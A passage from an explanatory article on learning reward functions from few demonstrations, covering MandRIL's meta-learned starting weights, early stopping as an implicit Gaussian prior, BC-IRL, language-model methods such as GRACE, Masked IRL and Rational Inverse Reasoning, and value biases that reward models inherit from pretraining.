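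The park example is small enough to work through both loops by hand. The lawn has a reward of 0 and the paving has a reward of u × v, where v is how strongly the network responds to the difference between the surfaces and u is how much that difference counts. Half the town takes the paving four times in five, and the other half takes the lawn just as often. If u starts at 0, both surfaces have the same initial reward, whatever the value of v.

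For a pedestrian who prefers paving, the gradient with respect to the paving's reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, as before, so one inner step of size 1 raises u by 0.3v. If v is 0.1, the paving's reward becomes 0.003, and the model still predicts an almost even split. If v is 2, the reward becomes 1.2, and the model predicts paving on 77 per cent of walks. For a pedestrian who prefers lawn, the same step from v = 2 leads the model to predict paving on 23 per cent of walks. Both starting points describe a pedestrian with no preference, but one step changes the predictions substantially only when v is 2.

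The outer loop finds the better start by increasing v, because a larger v lowers the held-out loss for both kinds of pedestrian. Training settles at v = 2.15, where a single step takes the reward to the correct value for each kind, 1.39 or −1.39.

### The gradient through the inner step

To improve the start, the learner has to know how changing θ affects the loss after adaptation. A change in θ moves the adapted weights directly, but it also alters the inner step, since the gradient is different at the new start. The chain rule combines the two effects:

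gradient at θ = (I − aH) × gradient of the held-out loss at θ_i

I is the identity matrix, and H is the *curvature*, the matrix of second derivatives of the inner loss at θ. Leaving out H gives a *first-order* method, which needs less computation. In the park example at v = 0.1, the first-order gradient for v has the right sign but is half the right size.

Part of H depends on how the expected visits respond to a change in reward. Xu and colleagues prove that this response equals the covariance of the visits. An indifferent pedestrian visits the paving with probability 0.5, so the variance of that visit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Raising the paving's reward by 0.1 therefore raises its expected visits by about 0.025. The covariance between paving and lawn is −0.25, because the lawn loses every visit the paving gains. The rest of H arises because the network's rewards are not a linear function of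 its weights.

Each of these gradients takes a lot of computation in IRL. In image recognition, MAML passes some labelled images forward and backward through the network. A reward network's loss depends on the behaviour its rewards imply, so the learner has to recompute the policy and its expected visits after every change to the weights. Xu and colleagues used batches of 16 tasks in SpriteWorld, so each update of θ requires 32 of these calculations with one inner step and 64 with three.

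The planner also has to know the environment's dynamics, in both training and new tasks. On a SpriteWorld map, it needs a table of which of the 400 cells each of the eight moves leads to. No such table exists for a robot arm or a busy street, and Xu and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work. For each SpriteWorld training task, they also stored the optimal policy and visits under the true costs, which saves computation but requires the designer to know the rewards already.

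Once the outer loop is finished, the learner adapts to a new task by counting the visits in the new demonstrations and repeating the inner step, starting from θ. Xu and colleagues trained with one to three inner steps but found that results on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps.

### Why stopping early acts as a prior

Stopping early helps with the pedestrian whose five recorded walks all used the paving, because however large the reward for paving, a larger one fits that record better. If the learner starts from indifference and changes only the reward for paving, in steps of size 1, it predicts paving on 80 per cent of future walks after four steps and on 95 per cent after twenty. The number of steps therefore determines how much weight the record gets.

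When the loss is quadratic, this effect matches a Gaussian prior exactly. Take a single weight x with best-fitting value x* and loss

L(x) = (h/2)(x − x*)²

where h is the curvature. A large h means that the demonstrations determine x sharply. The gradient is h(x − x*), so a step of size a multiplies the remaining distance to x* by 1 − ah. After k steps from the start x₀, the learner has covered a fraction

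1 − (1 − ah)^k

of the way to the best fit.

Now suppose the learner goes all the way to the minimum but pays a penalty for leaving the start, as in Gleave and Habryka's method:

(h/2)(x − x*)² + (λ/2)(x − x₀)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of x* and x₀, which lies a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to the best fit. The two methods give the same answer when

λ = h(1 − ah)^k / (1 − (1 − ah)^k)

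This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on x₀ with variance 1/λ. The formula requires ah to be below 1, since larger steps overshoot. The formula gives the following results for steps of size 0.1.

| Curvature h | Steps | Share of the way covered | Equivalent penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | almost 100% | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18% | 0.45 |

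After twenty steps, the prior has almost no influence where the demonstrations are informative but still dominates where they provide little information. For small h, λ is close to 1/(ak), so the prior's variance, 1/λ, is roughly the step size times the number of steps.

The pond in the park shows what this means for rewards. A pedestrian who rates it 5 below the paving visits it about once in 190 walks, so the variance of the visit is only 0.005. With that curvature, twenty steps of size 0.1 cover about 1 per cent of the distance. The pond keeps almost exactly the reward that the start gave it. (Where the curvature is zero, it keeps that reward for good.)

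In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to MAML. They took the formula for many weights from *Equivalence of regularization and truncated iteration for general ill-posed problems*, in which Santos (1996) proved that a broad class of penalty methods and stopped iterative methods are equivalent, even when the data leave some directions undetermined. Grant and colleagues concluded that, for a linear model with squared error, a few gradient steps from the starting point give exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on that point.

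The outer loop estimates the centre of that prior from the training tasks. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes*, which means choosing the prior that makes the observed data most probable. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf averaged over many possible populations, but MandRIL learns a single starting point. MandRIL also does not estimate the prior's variance in weight space, which depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature.

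This is why it matters if the number of steps differs between training and use. At h = 0.1, increasing the number of steps from three to twenty reduces the equivalent penalty from 3.3 to 0.45. Further steps helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the prior implied by their training procedure was too strong for the new tasks.

### Where the analogy fails

An ordinary prior is fixed before the demonstrations are observed, but the penalty that matches early stopping depends on h, so the strength of this "prior" varies with the demonstrations.

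MandRIL averages visits over the demonstrations, so extra demonstrations make the target x* more accurate but do not increase the curvature. At h = 0.1, one step covers 1 per cent of the distance whether the learner has one demonstration or fifty. Under a fixed Gaussian prior with λ = 9.9, one demonstration would also move the estimate 1 per cent of the way, but fifty would move it 34 per cent. A user who wants new demonstrations to outweigh the starting point therefore has to take more or larger steps as well as collect more demonstrations.

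For deep networks, the loss isn't quadratic in the weights. Its curvature changes along the path and can be negative, in which case the formula gives no sensible prior. Xu and colleagues call the Gaussian reading a coarse approximation for such networks and think the adapted weights are unlikely to be the mode of a posterior. Grant and colleagues preserve the link to Bayes by treating the stopping rule as an implicit prior. This is a reasonable way to describe the bias, but a designer can't use it to work out how probable any particular reward is.

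Distances between weights are also a poor guide to distances between rewards. In the park, v = 0.1 and v = 2 give the same reward at the start, but one step changes the reward 400 times as much with v = 2 as with v = 0.1. In effect, v = 0.1 gives a narrow prior centred on indifference, and v = 2 gives a broad one. By adjusting the features, the outer loop can therefore learn how readily each reward should change, even with a fixed step size.

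MandRIL returns one reward and no measure of its uncertainty. Grant and colleagues tried to add a measure of uncertainty to MAML with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the adapted weights. On a toy problem of fitting waves, samples from this Gaussian varied more when the data were less informative. On a standard test of recognising new kinds of image from one example each, accuracy rose from 48.7 to 49.4 per cent, a gain smaller than the 1.8-point margin of error. Xu and colleagues suggest that MandRIL might benefit from a more fully Bayesian treatment, but did not develop one.

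### Results in SpriteWorld and in houses

In SpriteWorld, Xu and colleagues trained MandRIL on 1,000 of the roughly 485,000 tasks that the hundred sprites allow. They tested it on 32 new tasks, each with a rearranged map, and measured the value lost by planning with the inferred reward.

With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost much less value than the same network trained from random weights. Training from scratch matched MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations and was the strongest alternative, ahead of two networks that took the demonstrations as an extra input and tended to overfit. Compared with starting from scratch, ordinary pretraining on a single task made little difference, and pretraining on all the tasks made the results worse.

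The second experiment used SUNCG, a collection of virtual houses. In some tasks the agent had to fetch an object, and in others it only had to navigate to a place. It saw four small images, facing different directions, with 61 channels of information about what was in the scene. The experiment had 1,004 training tasks and 236 test tasks, plus others in houses absent from training. Each episode lasted at most 40 steps. Xu and colleagues started each episode with a random walk, because an agent with a fixed starting place could succeed by memorising the demonstrated route.

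The learner received five demonstrations of each new task and took up to ten gradient steps. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Learner | Fetching | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Same network from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% |
| Ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuning | 37.3% | 83.7% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% |
| DAgger | 1.0% | 12.8% |

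DAgger trains a policy to copy the expert's actions and queries the expert for the action to take in states the policy reaches. Its poor results show that five demonstrations are too few for copying but enough for some methods that infer a reward.

The learned start raised success by 9.9 points in fetching but only 2.8 points in navigation. If the 236 test tasks divide about evenly between the two types, as the full collection does, those gains are roughly twelve fetching tasks and three navigation tasks. Confirming the navigation gain would take more than three runs. However, the comparison may have favored the learner without prior training, because Xu and colleagues let it use momentum, a standard aid to gradient descent, while MandRIL used plain gradient steps.

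The advantage may be smaller in the houses because the image channels there already carry semantic labels, leaving less to learn from earlier tasks. In SpriteWorld, the learner has to work out what a barracks looks like from raw colours. Xu and colleagues did not vary the observations within either world, so the experiments can't confirm this explanation.

### Why ordinary pretraining hurt

*Negative transfer* means doing worse on a new task because of what was learned on earlier ones. Pretraining on all the tasks led to negative transfer, since it did worse in both worlds than starting from random weights. It used the same training tasks and the same kind of network as MandRIL, so the difference between their results must come from what each method optimised.

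Ordinary pretraining follows the average gradient across tasks, so it moves towards the single reward that fits them all best. But the SpriteWorld tasks conflict. The barracks, for example, is the goal in one task and an obstacle in another. Any of the three sprites can be the goal, so without demonstrations a sprite's appearance gives almost no information about its role. The best single reward therefore gives every sprite about the same value, and training does little to make the network learn features that distinguish them.

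The divided town has the same problem. When u = 0, the pooled gradient for u is (0.5 − 0.5) × v, and for v it is (0.5 − 0.5) × u. Both are zero, so pretraining leaves v at its random initial value. MandRIL's outer loop raises v because it measures the loss after the reward has been adapted to each kind of pedestrian separately.

This is a better explanation of why pretraining was useless than of why it was harmful. Pretraining may do harm because the learner has only a few steps to undo the shared reward, which gives all sprites a common value, and then learn the distinctions it needs. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results fit it, because pretraining on one task, which contains no conflicting goals, did no harm.

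This makes the poor performance of MandRIL's unadapted reward less surprising. The starting reward can include preferences that all tasks share, such as preferring dirt to grass, but preferences that vary, such as which building to visit, must be learned from each task's demonstrations. To allow this, the starting reward needs features that recognise each building and weights that let one demonstrated walk change a building's reward wherever that building appears. Without adaptation, the agent has the shared preferences but no particular building to visit.

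A learned start can also be useful without adaptation when the tasks have more in common. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) describes a starting policy trained by a first-order method on six goals and tested on three others. Without adaptation, the policy reached the new goals in 75 per cent of episodes. One well-estimated gradient step raised this to as much as 86 per cent. Learning from scratch needed about 2,000 trajectories to match the unadapted policy's score.

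Training that starting policy took 90,000 trajectories, about as many as it would save across 45 new agents. The comparison is indirect because these agents received rewards rather than having to infer them. It still shows that learned starting points need not perform poorly before adaptation.

### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

MandRIL adapts the reward in its inner loop and computes the resulting policy exactly. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead puts a policy update in the inner loop. The policy explores the environment and takes one step of reinforcement learning under the current reward. The learner then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's and computes how the reward should change so that the next policy update will bring the two sets of actions closer. "BC" stands for behavioural cloning, or copying an expert's actions, but *BC-IRL* uses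 the copying error to update only the reward.

BC-IRL doesn't need a table of dynamics, since its policy can learn by trial and error in a simulator. It also favours different rewards from maximum entropy IRL. According to Szot and colleagues, maximum entropy IRL tends to place high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards elsewhere, which is enough to identify the expert's behaviour but gives little guidance to an agent that starts somewhere else. BC-IRL has to provide useful rewards wherever the policy explores, because otherwise the policy's next update won't bring it closer to the expert.

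Szot and colleagues first tested this with a point that had to reach the centre of a plane. Four demonstrations approached the centre along the arms of an X. Adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward, while BC-IRL learned one that sloped towards the centre from every side. When new policies started in places the demonstrations had not covered, their average final error was 0.04 with BC-IRL, 0.53 with adversarial IRL and 0.36 with exact maximum entropy IRL.

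The last two averages come from only three runs and are smaller than their standard errors, so their sizes are uncertain. With three times as much training, adversarial IRL's error also fell to 0.08. Its reward did identify the centre, but made it hard to find.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm provides better evidence. The learner received 100 demonstrations of the arm reaching for goals in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. Szot and colleagues then used the finished rewards to train new policies for goals in larger cubes, up to about 21 times the original volume. The table compares the success rates of these policies with those of two policies transferred directly.

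| Side of the new cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, adversarial IRL reward | BC-IRL's old policy | Copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% | 35% |

The reward usually transferred better than the policy, but in the largest cube only a good reward made a large difference. The choice of outer loss mattered a great deal there, since both methods had the same demonstrations and succeeded almost every time in the original cube.

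Each reward update in BC-IRL responds to the current policy's mistakes, so the reward might become a set of corrections for that policy and fail to train another. The results with new policies make this less likely, at least for reaching tasks. But they don't show that the reward captures why the expert wants to reach the goal, or what the expert would give up to get there.

BC-IRL learns from one kind of task and has no prior estimated from other tasks. Szot and colleagues left MandRIL out of their comparison because MandRIL needs demonstrations of each new task, whereas BC-IRL reuses a learned reward without new demonstrations. MandRIL helps when the demonstrator's aim is new, while BC-IRL helps when the aim is familiar but the starting or goal position is new.

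### Later work on learned starts

Few researchers seem to have built directly on MandRIL. In their 2026 survey of related methods, Liu and Zhang list three that infer a code for each task, but only MandRIL learns a starting point. This is probably in part because MandRIL requires known dynamics. The method for large crowds in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, for example, uses codes and does not assume access to the transition probabilities. Liu and Zhang did not test MandRIL, so their experiments do not show how well a learned starting point would work for robot manipulation.

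*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two loops to infer what individual users want from a language model, a setting that needs no planner. The method learns from users' choices between pairs of answers rather than from demonstrations, so it is closely related to IRL. Each user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of K functions, as with Abbeel and Ng's features, but the method learns these functions and shares them among all users.

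The inner loop adapts only the weights, which start at the same values for every user. The probability that a user prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards, through the same exponential formula that gives the odds of paving against lawn. The outer loop uses other choices by the same users to improve both the starting weights and the shared functions.

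This design removes two of MandRIL's difficulties. The loss compares two given answers, so the learner doesn't have to compute a policy or its expected visits. The reward is also linear in the weights during adaptation, which makes the loss convex and the Gaussian interpretation of early stopping more accurate than for a whole network. Cai and colleagues sum the loss over a user's choices instead of averaging it, so extra feedback moves the weights further in the same number of steps. However, the design narrows the hypothesis space to combinations of the K functions.

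Cai and colleagues report that their method adapted to new users better than the alternatives they tested. They also changed the outer loss. MandRIL adds up the held-out losses with equal weight, which favours a starting point that suits the majority. A few choices may then not be enough to adapt it to users with unusual preferences. Their version gives more weight to users whose loss remains high after adaptation.

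## Language models as a source of prior knowledge

A pretrained language model may eliminate much of the work of collecting the training tasks from which a learner estimates a prior.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. That text includes recipes, complaints, game rules, manuals and computer code, which contain a lot of information about what people want. When asked why a pedestrian keeps walking round a lawn instead of across it, the model is much more likely to mention wet shoes or a sign than a dislike of the colour green. A language model can therefore supply much of V, the background that many tasks share, before the learner sees any demonstrations.

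Researchers use a language model's prior knowledge by having the model write candidate reward functions as code, pick out the parts of the state that matter, or propose goals for a separate planner to score.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function as a Python program. The method needs expert trajectories and, for contrast, trajectories from an agent that acts at random.

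1. The language model reads a sample of the expert trajectories and writes a first set of programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number.
2. The learner scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from the others.
3. The learner picks a program, favouring high scores, and shows the language model its code, some states it got wrong and the values it gave them. The model writes a corrected version. The learner keeps the best 20 programs and repeats this step for up to 100 generations.
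4. A new agent trains on the best program's reward. Its trajectories join the contrast set, where they expose loopholes in the reward, and the search resumes.

The score, called *fitness*, comes from adversarial IRL, with a program in place of the reward network:

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over other states

D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s))

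Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. If this probability is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21. A program therefore scores well by giving high values to the expert's states and low values to the rest. The learner can't use gradients to improve the code, so it relies on the language model to rewrite it.

This formula does not measure how plausible a program is. A program that only listed the expert's states and gave each a high value would fit the training data as well as one that captured the task. The search tends to avoid such programs because of how language models usually write code, and because the prompt includes a hand-written request for a function "generic enough to handle variations". Together, these two influences make up the prior.

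A program for BabyAI, a grid world of balls, keys, boxes and doors, illustrates these habits. It returns 100 when a target object is in the cell directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest one. An earlier version accepted any position next to the object.

Sapora and colleagues also tested GRACE on four simulated robots. They compared it with AIRL and with GAIL, a related method that uses a classifier's output directly as the reward. The table gives average returns over five runs. GRACE used either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per robot.

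| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3 | GAIL, 10 trajectories | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

With 10 trajectories, GRACE beat GAIL on every robot; there is no AIRL figure for that setting. With 200, the older methods mostly caught up. GRACE was clearly ahead of AIRL on Ant. With GPT-4o it fell just below AIRL on Walker, but its results there varied so much between runs that the difference means little. On Humanoid, GRACE lost to both methods by roughly 600 to 700 points. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning over the long lists of numbers that describe this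 robot.

These robots are an odd test of knowledge about intentions, because the programs receive numbered features without names. A published reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, adds and subtracts multiples of those features according to which values are typical of the expert, and contains nothing about hopping. Its comments are also unreliable. One describes a bonus when feature 0 is negative, but the code subtracts twice the size of the negative value. A person can catch such a mistake because the code is readable, but only if they check it against the comments.

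BabyAI suits a language model better because its objects have types and colours. Sapora and colleagues measured accuracy there on held-out trajectories, where 1.0 means that every expert state gets a higher value than every contrast state. A single expert trajectory gave useful accuracy, and eight gave perfect accuracy across 20 levels. With enough expert trajectories, accuracy reached 0.95 with only one contrast trajectory.

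A BabyAI episode ends when the agent succeeds, so Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as good. This helped the learner by building in the assumption that the task was to reach a certain final state. The same assumption could not be made about a pedestrian who takes the long way round. The table shows how often agents trained on each reward succeeded.

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 trajectories | GAIL, 2,000 trajectories |
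|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Pick up an object | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Several tasks, one shared reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

With only eight trajectories, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most levels. GRACE can do better than the true reward because its programs also reward progress, while the true reward is given only at the end.

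Some of the reward programs GRACE wrote did not capture the task correctly. On the level with two doors, its reward often ignored the order in which the agent should open them. On a level about sorting balls into rooms, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a suitable contrast trajectory easily corrects either error, but someone has to notice that the trajectory is missing.

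GRACE is biased towards short programs built from concepts that have names, such as "door", "red" and "in front of". The game programs of Davidson and colleagues had a similar bias, but they had to adapt a language by hand, whereas in GRACE the language model supplies the vocabulary. These concepts are of little use if the program can't detect them. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", which is hard to write as a program on raw pixels because the program would first have to recognise a cat.

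### Which parts of the state matter

When a person guides a robot's arm to carry a mug of coffee the long way round a laptop, they may want to protect the laptop, keep the mug close to themselves, or both. To reduce this ambiguity, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction, such as "stay away from the laptop", and uses a language model to work out which parts of the state the instruction concerns.

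The state has 19 numbers: 12 for the position and orientation of the robot's hand, three each for the positions of the human and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o takes the instruction and a description of the state and returns a *mask*, m, which has a 1 for each relevant number and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For the laptop instruction, a correct mask has a 1 for each of the six numbers that give the positions of the hand and the laptop, and a 0 for the other 13.

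The reward is a neural network that takes both the state and the instruction as input. Training minimises

maximum entropy loss + λ × masking loss

where the masking loss adds up

|r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

over all states in the demonstrations and all numbers j that the mask marks as irrelevant. If the table is irrelevant, a reward that changes when the table's height changes incurs a penalty.

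In Bayesian terms, the penalty multiplies the prior probability of a reward function by exp(−λ × masking loss). Rewards that depend on a masked number become less plausible but remain possible. Hwang and colleagues compared this with the cruder method of setting every masked number to zero, which gives such rewards a prior probability of zero. If the mask excludes the laptop by mistake, the learned reward cannot depend on the laptop, however many demonstrations there are. With perfect masks, both methods beat a network that received the instruction but no mask. With GPT-4o's masks, setting numbers to zero worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty still helped.

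The simulated people in this test cared about up to five things, such as the distance from the laptop or the tilt of the mug. They could want, avoid or ignore each one, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case of ignoring everything. Hwang and colleagues trained the network on 40 of these and fine-tuned it on 30 new ones, so the language model reduced the need for demonstrations but did not replace the training tasks. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two trajectories, and the masking loss raised this rate by up to 15 per cent. The network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well, and the method that sets numbers to zero needed up to a third more.

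People often give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away". To complete them, Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it for a fuller instruction that would explain why the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the arm bends away from the table and the shortest path does not, the answer should be "stay away from the table". When several answers fit, GPT-5 returns them all. Its answers included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time, and it gave an average of 1.12 answers per case. The next table shows the effect on the masks.

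| Instruction | Numbers marked relevant that were relevant | Relevant numbers that the mask included |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Even for clear instructions, about a fifth of the numbers the model marked as relevant were irrelevant. This error requires some extra data but does little harm, because the network can still learn from the demonstrations to ignore those numbers.

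Hwang and colleagues also used a real robot arm, on which two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. They used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories and measured how far the chosen trajectory fell short of the best one. GPT-4o's masks reduced this shortfall by 44.8 per cent compared with no mask, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4 per cent.

The bias here is *sparse relevance*, the assumption that an instruction concerns a few things and the reward should ignore the rest. This was true of the simulated people, who gave no weight to anything their instructions left out. But a real person who says "stay away from the laptop" also doesn't want hot coffee in their lap. If the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, the loss pushes the reward to ignore it. A language model could probably list many of the wishes that this instruction, like the request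 to fetch a cup, leaves unsaid, but the prompt covers only the instruction.

### Goals that a planner scores

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers the task from one to three demonstrations, without instructions. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, proposes explanations as Python programs. Each program takes a scene and returns goals, their order and constraints to satisfy along the way. For example, one program specifies that whichever utensils are on the table should go in a pot, upright and in order of size. A planner then calculates the likelihood for Bayes' rule from how sensible the demonstrations would have been if the program described the demonstrator's intention.

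A program gets no support if the demonstration fails to achieve its goals. Otherwise, the planner looks for other plans that would have achieved them and samples many ways of carrying out each plan. It summarises a plan's cost as

F = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × cost))

where failed attempts contribute zero to the average. The probability of choosing a plan falls exponentially as F rises. Suppose β is 1 and the planner samples four attempts at each of two plans. All four attempts at the reliable plan succeed at a cost of 2, so its F is 2. The risky plan succeeds once, at a cost of 1, and fails three times, so its F is about 2.4. The model expects a sensible person to prefer the reliable plan, even though the risky one includes the cheapest attempt. Comparing plans also lets the learner interpret detours. As in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, a detour suggests a subgoal only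 if a more direct route was available.

The likelihood is also higher for programs that make the behaviour less of a coincidence. If only one in fifty efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps it upright throughout, a demonstration that does so is about fifty times as probable under a program that requires an upright mug as under one that doesn't. By the same reasoning, the likelihood would also be high for overly specific programs, such as one that requires the mug to end up at exact coordinates. Zandonati and colleagues can add a penalty for long programs, but they mainly rely on the vision-language model to propose sensible ones.

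After each round, the model receives the scores and the planner's diagnosis of what went wrong, and it revises its proposals. There are usually three rounds. The program with the highest score is chosen, and the score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to propose that program. Suggesting a program repeatedly therefore gives it no advantage, but the model must suggest it at least once for it to be chosen. This means that the language model's prior works mainly by setting the hypothesis space, as it also does in GRACE.

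*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, a 2025 paper on inferring preferences, gives the language model a larger role. The model proposes the hypotheses and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. Only the last step, applying Bayes' rule, uses ordinary arithmetic instead of the model. Zandonati and colleagues instead compute the likelihood with the planner, where its assumptions are explicit.

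They tested their method on 35 tasks that involve moving coloured shapes around a table. The difficulty is mainly spatial in 25 of these, as in "put the circles in the corners". The other ten add logic, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes otherwise. The baseline used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could revise its own answers but received no scores from the planner. The table shows how often the resulting behaviour was correct in new scenes.

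| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Spatial with logic | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Two extra demonstrations added 28 points with the planner's scores but only 4 without those scores. The language model could propose reasonable goals, but it made poor use of further evidence by itself.

Zandonati and colleagues also asked 24 people to watch the demonstrations and describe each task, and excluded one who misunderstood the survey. The method matched people's accuracy when it was allowed five guesses and they were allowed one, and exceeded it with ten. On a real robot, it found the right program for three of four long tasks after a single demonstration. After three demonstrations, it behaved correctly in new scenes 57 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the planner's scores.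 Four tasks are too few to estimate how often it would work in a home.

The method can't recognise an intention that the person never achieves. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the program "put the mug on the coaster" gets a likelihood of zero. Zandonati and colleagues accept this in return for faster inference.

This prior is biased towards goals that people write about. It fits the test well, because each task can be stated in a sentence or two. But how often a goal appears in text may differ from how often people have it. Gareth Wild's car-park project appears in a scientific paper, but few people record that they stepped round a puddle. Zandonati and colleagues also point out that they cannot update this prior with data, because it belongs to a large external model. A household that keeps its mugs in an unusual place would have to demonstrate this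 every time.

### A prior that nobody chose

No one chose a language model's prior over reward functions or wrote down its probabilities, so researchers can only measure parts of it from the model's outputs. By contrast, a designer who picks a Gaussian prior knows its variance, and a researcher who estimates a prior from 1,000 tasks can list those tasks.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every language model tested favoured heads when predicting a coin flip. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions generally gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, even when the prompt specified a different bias. Larger models were not much better. Such errors are easy to see for a coin but harder to detect in a prior over reward functions, because there is no agreed figure for, say, how often people want a mug kept upright.

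*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes *iterated learning*, a method psychologists use to measure such hidden priors. A person or model sees some data and estimates a quantity. The experimenter generates new data from that estimate, asks for another estimate, and repeats the process. The influence of the original data fades, and after many rounds the estimates follow the prior. This works only if each answer is a random draw from the posterior. If a model always gives its single best guess instead, its chain of answers may not reveal its prior.

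The best measurements of inherited values concern *reward models*, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model is usually a language model that has been further trained to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

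The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers from Gemma-based models concerned relationships and none concerned achievement, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

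The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models, before anyone had trained them on preferences. To compare two models directly, Christian and colleagues used the formula that links a reward to the model trained on it:

p(answer after training) ∝ p(answer before training) × exp(β × reward)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. The rule also works in reverse, so the difference between two models' log probabilities acts as the reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues weighted this difference by how probable each word was, to keep very rare words from dominating. Under the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lower than everything except a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and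 the gap generally grew with model size.

They then trained reward models from both Llama and Gemma on identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between the two. A third family of models, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

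The pretrained weights act as a prior in the same way as MandRIL's initial weights. But MandRIL trains its initial weights to adapt well to new rewards, whereas pretraining optimizes the weights to predict text, and the preference for freedom or love is a by-product.

These figures don't transfer directly to GRACE, Masked IRL or Rational Inverse Reasoning, which use a language model's output and never turn its weights into a reward. However, the bias is present in the pretrained models' word probabilities, so it could affect which goals they propose. If someone leaves a well-paid job, one model might suggest independence as the goal and another family, and a few observations may not be enough to decide between them. GRACE performed similarly with two different language models, but its tasks involved walking robots and coloured balls, where such values hardly matter.

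### Test tasks in the training text

Xu and colleagues could keep SpriteWorld's test tasks out of training, but someone who uses a language model usually can't check whether its training text contained the test tasks, or even the code for their reward functions. If it did, the reward function the model outputs may come from that text instead of being inferred from the demonstrations.

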